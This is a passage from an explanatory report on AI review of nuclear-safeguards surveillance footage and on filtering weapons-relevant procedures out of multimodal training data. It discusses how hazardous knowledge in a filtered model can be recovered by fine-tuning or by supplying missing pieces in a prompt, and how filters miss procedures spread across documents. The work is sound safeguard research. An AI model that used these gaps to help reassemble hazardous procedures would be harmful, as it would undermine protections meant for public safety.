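An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises, labels it and gives a confidence score. This lets it flag a cask without also flagging a worker.

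Such detectors are hard to train for nuclear sites because buildings and containers vary from site to site and confidentiality rules prevent developers from seeing most images. Cui and colleagues took a network that had already learned basic shapes from pictures of everyday objects and trained it further on a few hundred photographs of drums and other containers. It reached a mean average precision of about 81% on video from a waste-packaging building. At the Joint Research Centre, Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022), in *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, instead combined computer-generated images with a small number of real ones, with promising early results in a laboratory.

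A team from the IAEA and two US national laboratories later tested a detector on 475 surveillance images and reported a mean average precision of 92.9% for spent-fuel casks (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*).

*Average precision* measures how well a detector ranks its correct boxes above its mistakes. Suppose a set of images contains three casks and the detector draws four boxes. In order of confidence, they contain a cask, a crane, a cask and a cask. When the detector reaches its first cask, one box out of one is correct. At the second cask, two out of three are correct, and at the third, three out of four. The average precision is:

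(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.81

If the crane had ranked last, the result would have been 1. Mean average precision is the average of this score over all the types of object in the test. A box usually counts as correct only if it overlaps closely enough with one that a person drew. Cui and colleagues found that carelessly drawn boxes in the test data lowered their score.

So a score of 92.9% doesn't mean that the detector found 92.9% of the casks. In the example, the detector found all three casks but scored 81%. The measure also doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise at the threshold an inspector would use. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on 475 images could, by the rule of three, have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. On 100,000 images, that rate would produce about 600 false alarms, compared with fewer than ten images that matter.

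Finding a cask is not enough to find an event, because a cask may stand in one place for days and a perfect detector would report it in every frame.

### Telling in from out

To recognise a transfer, software has to detect which way the cask moved. Footage of a crane lowering a cask into a pond, played backwards, looks much like a crane lifting one out. As with shuffled videos, software that scores each frame separately can't distinguish lowering from lifting.

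Thomas and colleagues addressed this with a *recurrent neural network*, which processes frames in order and retains information from earlier ones. They reported initial success in training it to indicate when casks enter or leave a pool. This is early evidence that such a network can learn to recognize a specific event at a known type of site, which is much easier than following an unfamiliar laboratory procedure.

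A simpler program might do the same job with an object detector. The detector would record the cask's position in each frame, and a short rule would compare the positions to work out which way the cask moved. This only works with a fixed camera, because a moving camera could make a stationary cask seem to move.

### Looking for the unusual without labels

All these detectors need someone to decide in advance what to look for. Inspectors also want to catch things nobody has thought of, and they can't collect labelled examples of those. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories therefore tried a network called PredNet, which learns from ordinary footage by predicting the next frame. When the real frame differs greatly from the prediction, something unusual may be happening. The irregularity score is the average squared difference between the two:

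score = (1/N) × Σ (Pᵢ − Aᵢ)²

Here N is the number of pixels, Pᵢ is the predicted value of pixel *i*, and Aᵢ is its actual value.

For *Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection in Video* (Smith, 2019), researchers filmed people moving a container about five feet tall into and out of a vault in the floor. Smith trained the network only on containers leaving the building, and it then gave much higher anomaly scores to containers coming in. Only the movement was new, so a detector that merely recognised containers would have scored both about the same.

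In *A Deep Learning Method For Spatio-temporal Detection Of Atypical Activity*, Smith, Hannasch and colleagues (2021) ran a later test on four exits and three entries. They plotted the score over time and added a heat map to show where in the picture the prediction had failed. However, some of the test footage had also been in the training data. The network may have predicted those exits well partly because it had been trained on them, which would exaggerate the contrast with the entries.

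The method also has a limit that better training wouldn't remove, because "unusual" means only that the movement differs from the training footage. A delivery that the operator declared months ago can score high, and an undeclared removal can score low if it looks like every other removal. Inspectors need the declaration to tell these apart. Smith also left open whether the network would flag too much in daily use, which could matter a great deal when so few images are relevant.

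### What inspectors use now

The IAEA's current software for reviewing footage is Next Generation Surveillance Review. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes how it handles cask movements at CANDU plants. Servers analyse images as cameras transmit them, and the software flags possible events and fills in a draft report. Inspectors then examine and interpret the events. In tests, the system was far more accurate than the usual motion detection.

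The IAEA reported that by mid-2025 it had authorised this kind of analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It also reported that the analysis saved inspectors a substantial amount of time. This is operational use, but on a small scale for an agency with so many cameras.

The European Union's nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, has gone further with a tool called the Next Generation Model Trainer. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the number of events needing close manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11. The centre, which developed the tool, says it still catches everything that matters. Euratom inspectors were introducing it across the EU in May 2026. In 2025, the IAEA planned to add the tool to its review software, alongside its existing object detector.

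*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that inspectors use to train a separate model for each camera and area of interest. Each model combines a general vision model with a small classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer. Most of the context comes from the setting, since each model handles only one view of one room. However, a model for one area may miss irregular activity in another, which is the weakness VideoZoom was meant to fix.

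General-purpose models are at an earlier stage. IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a January 2025 workshop, recommended exploring whether models that handle both images and text could detect unexpected movements. It also said that small, specialised tools are often more reliable than broad ones, and that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried such models at a training exercise, where users could search footage by typing a description. Participants liked it, which is encouraging but doesn't show how accurate it is.

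### How far the comparison reaches

Inspectors and developers both look for something rare among many innocent pictures, and both need to know the order of the pictures to interpret what they find. A developer could use VideoZoom's time-ordered storyboard, for example.

The 98% reduction, from 700 to 11, would be very useful if it carried over to instructional videos. A developer with a million videos averaging 18 minutes would have about 15,700 left to review, or 4,700 hours of viewing, which a small team could manage in a year. But the inspectors' models work on fixed cameras at known sites, and web videos come from too many rooms and cameras to train a separate model for each view.

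A filter also has no declaration to check the footage against. A video's title and description are the nearest equivalent, but the person who wrote them has no duty to be accurate. Nuclear operators might lie too, but their declarations are still useful because inspectors can test them against seals, counters and samples, whereas a developer usually has only the video.

An inspector knows what should happen and looks for departures from it, while a filter checks for a match with something dangerous. An anomaly detector trained on ordinary laboratory lessons might flag a video about restoring a harpsichord and pass a hazardous protocol, because the protocol would look like other laboratory work.

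Finally, inspectors look for diversion of material, not instructional content. Footage of an undeclared cask leaving a pond could be extremely important to the IAEA but would teach a viewer almost nothing about making a weapon. A training film in which every step goes as planned would not concern an inspector, but a developer might need to remove it.

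## Should a filter judge and remove single images or whole documents and videos?

A filter should usually judge the whole document or video, because a single picture rarely shows a procedure, but it doesn't have to delete everything it judges. In experiments with text, deleting small parts did less damage to useful knowledge than deleting whole documents. Deleting a few pictures and their captions might work the same way, if the filter can identify which ones the procedure depends on. Neither choice does much about a procedure spread over several documents, because a model can put the pieces together.

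### Deleting words instead of documents

The best evidence for removing small pieces rather than whole documents comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In that paper, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to train models that knew little medicine but still knew biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, after filtering out either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens.

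They filtered tokens in two ways. *Loss masking* leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* skips that training too, and replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder. Masking keeps the text readable but may let the model learn something from the medical words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents, and filtering worked better on larger models. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

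Token removal also made the models easier to control. After being trained briefly to refuse medical questions, models built on token-filtered data refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. Models built on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

This method deletes single tokens but uses the surrounding text to judge them, because a word like "virus" could come from a medical article or one about computer security. Rathi and Radford built their classifier from two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, and scored each token using both. To make the training labels, they marked tokens that strongly activated medical features inside a larger model. They then extended each mark to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so that the labels would cover whole phrases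 like "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

However, the classifier detects only whether a token is about medicine, not whether it completes a procedure. A similar classifier for darkroom chemistry would probably mark all three liquids on the film-developing page and every time listed in the table. It wouldn't distinguish the developer's dilution, which is hard to guess, from the stop bath, which tap water can replace. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a token's topic is only a proxy for how much the token adds to the unwanted ability.

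They also found that classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at marking tokens than those trained on token labels. If the same were true of images, experts could label whole documents as hazardous or harmless, and the classifier could identify which parts made a document hazardous.

### Training against whole documents

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in. They deleted the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. Once every 50 training steps, they also adjusted the model to predict some of the deleted documents worse, which they call suppression. To test the result, they trained each finished model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model.

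| Method | Tokens to catch up, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens to catch up, 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Deleting tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Deleting documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Deleting documents and suppressing some of them | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression was by far the most resistant method for the larger model. The protection was still weak in absolute terms, because 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain it.

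In both studies, deleting tokens gave more resistance than deleting documents, but the size of the advantage differed. By Rathi and Radford's figures, their largest model needed nearly nine times as much medical text to catch up after token removal as after document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, the ratio is about two. The studies used different model sizes and thresholds, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

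Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing whole documents worked better than suppressing only the medical tokens in them, in a comparison using their smallest model. With whole-document suppression, the model needed 3.1 times as much text to catch up as it did with document filtering alone. With two versions of token suppression, it needed 2.4 and 2.9 times as much. The difference is fairly small, and Glarou and Jaggi think errors in the token labels may explain part of it.

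This is compatible with the case for deleting small parts, which is that a deleted document may contain a lot of harmless text the model could have learned from. The documents used for suppression were the most medical 5% of the corpus, so they contained little other text worth keeping. Glarou and Jaggi expect that choosing individual tokens could become more useful if developers suppress documents with more mixed content.

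### Why pictures may behave differently

Both studies used only text, and deleting a picture removes much more than deleting a word. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, an open model from a group of mostly Swiss institutions. The model turns each square of 16 by 16 pixels into one token, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, about as many as a page or two of text. A developer could in principle blank out only some of the squares, such as those covering one line of a photographed recipe card, but neither text study shows whether a classifier could choose the right ones.

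Loss masking would also have very little effect on how the model learns from pictures in much of Apertus 1.5's training, because after the first stage the model learns to predict only text, so its image tokens are already masked in effect. It still learns from a picture, but only because the picture helps it predict the words that follow. To stop that, a developer would have to replace the picture or delete the words.

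Text and images probably differ most in the kind of judgement a filter has to make. A medical term is about medicine in nearly any document, and a sentence or two is often enough to settle the unclear cases. A photograph of someone pouring liquid into a tank becomes part of a hazardous procedure only when combined with other pictures, a caption or a table, which may be several pages away. The case for small deletions may well carry over to images, but an image filter would need much more context before making them.

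### Four rules on a million documents

Suppose a corpus has one million documents with 20 images each, and 100 of the documents contain a hazardous procedure. Each procedure depends on six of its document's images. A developer could choose from four rules:

- delete only the images that an image-level classifier flags
- delete any document that contains a flagged image
- judge whole documents and delete those that are hazardous
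- judge whole documents and delete only the parts that complete the procedure

The result depends on the error rates, which are all hypothetical here. The image-level classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images. It flags only 1% of the images in hazardous documents, because none of them looks dangerous alone. The document-level judge catches 90% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. When the developer deletes only parts, the judge chooses three images and their accompanying text in each flagged document. Deleting them ruins the procedure in 80% of the hazardous documents the judge catches.

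| Rule | Procedures stopped, out of 100 | Harmless documents affected | Harmless documents' images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged images | 6 | 19,800 | 20,000 |
| Delete documents with a flagged image | 18 | 19,800 | 396,000 |
| Judge and delete whole documents | 90 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Judge whole documents, delete parts | 72 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Deleting every document that contains a flagged image gives the worst trade-off between harmless documents deleted and procedures missed. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless image in a thousand, but a harmless document survives only if all 20 of its images pass. The chance of that is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so the rule deletes about 2% of harmless documents. It also misses 82 of the 100 procedures, because it still judges one image at a time.

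The 2% figure depends on false alarms being independent. They would probably cluster in documents such as chemistry textbooks. If they came in groups of five, 20,000 false alarms would affect only about 4,000 documents. Clustering would do less damage to the corpus as a whole but more to the model's knowledge of chemistry.

The document-level judge in this example is better than any measured so far. MiShield, the small model that Lv and colleagues trained to judge sets of pictures, wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless sets. At that rate, deleting whole documents would remove 98,000 harmless documents, containing nearly two million images. Deleting three images from each of those documents instead would remove about 294,000 images, still fewer than the 396,000 lost by deleting documents with a flagged image. The case for deleting only parts of documents is therefore stronger when the judge is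 less reliable.

Judging single images works well when one image is enough to teach the procedure. Suppose each hazardous document contained its whole procedure on one scanned page, and an image classifier that could read print caught 90% of those pages. Deleting flagged images would then remove 90 procedures along with 20,000 harmless images, the best result of the four rules. A developer therefore has good reason to check both each image for complete instructions and each document for instructions built up from several parts.

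Deleting parts has disadvantages that the table doesn't show. The filter has to delete the same information everywhere it appears, since removing a photograph of a label doesn't help if the caption or narration repeats the dilution. Deleting parts also leaves most of the procedure in the training data, so one more fact may be enough for the model to complete it. And the judge has to identify which part is hard to replace, an ability that none of the tests in earlier sections measured. The 80% in the example is only a guess.

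Whether to remove a whole document should depend partly on its length and purpose. If a web page contains little except the hazardous procedure, there is no reason to keep the rest. But deleting a 400-page laboratory manual because two pages are hazardous would lose 398 useful pages. When a developer deletes only parts of a document, a placeholder like the one Rathi and Radford used seems sensible because it keeps the steps before and after the gap from appearing consecutive.

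### What open collections do now

Open collections of images and text already use the first two rules, but mostly against pornography. Multimodal C4, for example, uses the first and OBELICS the second. *MONET*, whose images have no surrounding page, also searched for images its detectors had missed by inspecting the 100 most similar to a few known sexual ones. This kind of search works when harmful images resemble one another, but a scanned weapons protocol mostly resembles other scanned pages.

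The Apertus project did less new filtering of this kind. It removed personal information from text and checked the text for toxicity. For images, Xu and colleagues write that they mostly kept the filtering that each dataset's publishers had done. They also used network blocklists when downloading images, but did so to protect a shared supercomputer's internet connection. They state that the blocklists are not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content.

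MINT-1T is a public collection of interleaved documents whose raw files take up about 700 terabytes. Its web-page part keeps the address of each original page, so the project could exclude websites that had opted out of crawling, which removed roughly 2% of the collection. The project could not do this for many image datasets, because they recorded only where the image file was hosted. A weapons filter could also use page addresses, for instance to treat a school's website differently from an anonymous forum.

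A tool for deleting duplicate images worked poorly on documents. It reduced each image to a short code based on its general appearance, and different pages with the same layout could get the same code. Early tests on MINT-1T and other documents showed that it was deleting valid pages of text, so the project switched it off for later datasets of this kind.

The chip company NVIDIA publishes software for cleaning training data. Its guide *Interleaved Filters* describes four filters for documents that mix text and images. They detect blurred images, QR codes, an unusual ratio of images to words, and images that don't match the text. All four check for quality rather than danger. The guide recommends first running the three that need little computation, so that the matching filter, which needs a graphics processor, has fewer documents to score.

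Quality filters can still delete instructions by accident. For a balanced mixture of images and text, NVIDIA suggests keeping documents with no more than one image per ten words. The film-developing page has eight photographs and about 40 words, or one image per five words, so this limit would delete it. A wordier version with the same instructions and 20 words under each photograph would stay in the dataset.

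A filter can evaluate a whole illustrated document with little more computation than current methods use. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, built a small model called UniFilter that takes a document's images and text in their original order and gives the whole document one quality score. It processes 130 samples per second, about the same as a common method that can only compare one image with one caption. At that speed, a million samples would take just over two hours, though documents with 20 images would take longer.

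UniFilter's quality criteria work against a weapons filter. Their highest level describes a detailed document with well-placed, informative images, which also describes a good illustrated manual. A developer who keeps only high-scoring documents could end up with a larger share of clear instructions, both harmless and hazardous.

Wang and colleagues' training method for UniFilter could be useful, however. They took real images from the web and had a language model write accompanying text at four levels of quality, which gave them 80,000 labelled examples without human annotators. A developer could adapt this by writing two texts for the same harmless pictures, one that completes a procedure and one that doesn't. The classifier couldn't then find the right answer from the pictures alone, so it would have to learn from the combination. It would still need testing on real documents, because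 artificial examples misled Anthropic's text filter.

The Apertus project also shows that running a small vision-language model on an entire collection is practical. It used a 450-million-parameter model to sort its image data into categories such as charts and medical pictures. The image data for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model alone came to about 822 million samples. The project did this to describe the data, not to look for hazards, but a similar model could select laboratory procedures for a more careful check.

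None of the filters described for these collections and tools checks whether images and text together explain how to make a weapon.

### Judging a whole video

Judging whole videos takes far more computation, so developers have reason to save the slow methods for difficult cases. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a content-moderation system that works this way. It samples at most one frame per second, and a vision-language model reads the frames together with a written policy. A small classifier then uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the video belongs to each category in the policy. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the system accepts that category. Otherwise, a slower stage reads the probabilities and a caption for each frame, then reasons in writing before it decides.

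Nahin and colleagues report that SafeLens moderated real and AI-generated videos better than GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and earlier specialised models, and needed much less computation. They trained it on 48,000 examples from a collection of two million. Software had produced most of the collection's labels, and the team found several mistakes in a random sample. The team therefore estimated how each publicly available example would affect the model's answers on a more reliable set of videos, and discarded those likely to make the answers worse.

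This is good evidence that a whole-video judge doesn't have to be huge or slow. But SafeLens sends a video to the slower stage when the faster one has low confidence, and the faster one could pass a hazardous lesson with high confidence. A calm recording of someone measuring liquids at a bench, for example, looks like thousands of harmless lessons. A weapons filter would be safer if it chose videos for the slower stage by subject. Any video that seems to teach laboratory or engineering work on a sensitive topic would then get the careful check, however harmless it looked.

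The filter should also run before other software cuts a video into short training examples, like those in *2.5 Years in Class*. It can then judge the whole lesson and delete only the examples that contain the critical step. It should treat the transcript the same way as the frames.

### When the steps are in different documents

A filter that judges whole documents can still miss a procedure that is spread over several of them. One web page might list the developer that suits a certain film, and another the dilution for that developer. How much this matters depends on whether a model can combine facts it learned separately.

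Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. They taught models facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. They also trained the models on the combined questions and answers for 450 such pairs of facts, to show what was expected, and tested them on another 243 pairs for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

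All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts and usually combined them correctly when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, though they sometimes succeeded if both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Immediate answers were also correct about 20% of the time when one fact was invented and the other was real knowledge from pretraining, such as who created a programming language.

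*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in small models trained from scratch. The training text described 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, it also included statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The best model correctly answered 78% of new two-fact questions about this group. For people whose facts had only appeared separately, no model got more than 2% right, though the models could usually recall the separate facts.

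This is at most weak evidence that a developer could delete the documents that combine facts and leave the rest, because Karmim and colleagues didn't let their models reason in writing and their largest model had only 774 million parameters. They also leave open whether related facts that happen to appear near each other in long documents would be enough to teach the skill.

A later experiment suggests that the failure comes from the training method rather than a fixed limit of the models. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught models changed facts, such as a person having become a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 30% of such questions correctly without written reasoning. It had learned to say "Japan", but the internal layers that look up the second fact still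 represented the old country. Shi added a term to the training objective that pulled this internal representation towards the one the model has when it reads the word "Japan". Accuracy rose to 71%, higher than the 54% it achieved with the original facts. Two other models improved in the same way.

These results give developers little reason to rely on separation. Leading models now routinely reason in writing before they answer, which was enough to combine the facts in the test by Balesni and colleagues. Procedures may also be easier to reassemble than chains of facts. To find the birth city of Russ's spouse, a model has to identify the spouse first, but a person who wants to develop film can ask about the developer, the stop bath and the fixer in three separate questions and write down the answers.

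Users can also supply a missing piece themselves. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts from biology papers. For each abstract, a language model wrote a question that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and easy with it. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the abstract. An extra form of safety training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material stopped models from using the abstracts. But no model resisted an attacker who first trained it further on the subject and then supplied the abstract.

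O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may add little in such cases, because a person could use the same tool to find the information. Their point is fair for a fact that is useful by itself, but it is less reassuring when a filter has deleted only one step of a procedure, because a user who finds that step can get the others from the model. Deleting only part of a procedure therefore makes most sense when that part is hard to find anywhere.

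Checking every combination of documents isn't realistic. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and at UniFilter's speed one machine would need more than 120 years to judge them. If the developer first sorted the documents by subject into 10,000 equal groups, the machine could judge the roughly 50 million pairs within those groups in four or five days. But this would work only if related pages ended up in the same group. Wang and colleagues sorted OBELICS documents into 10,000 groups by averaging the features of their images. That method could easily put a page of photographs and the page with the matching table of quantities in different groups.

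Tutorials that continue over several pages of one website are easier to handle. If the collection keeps page addresses, as part of MINT-1T does, the developer can join the pages before the filter judges them. When a tutorial's pieces are on unrelated websites, it is probably better to search the whole corpus for the few steps that are hardest to replace and delete them wherever they appear.
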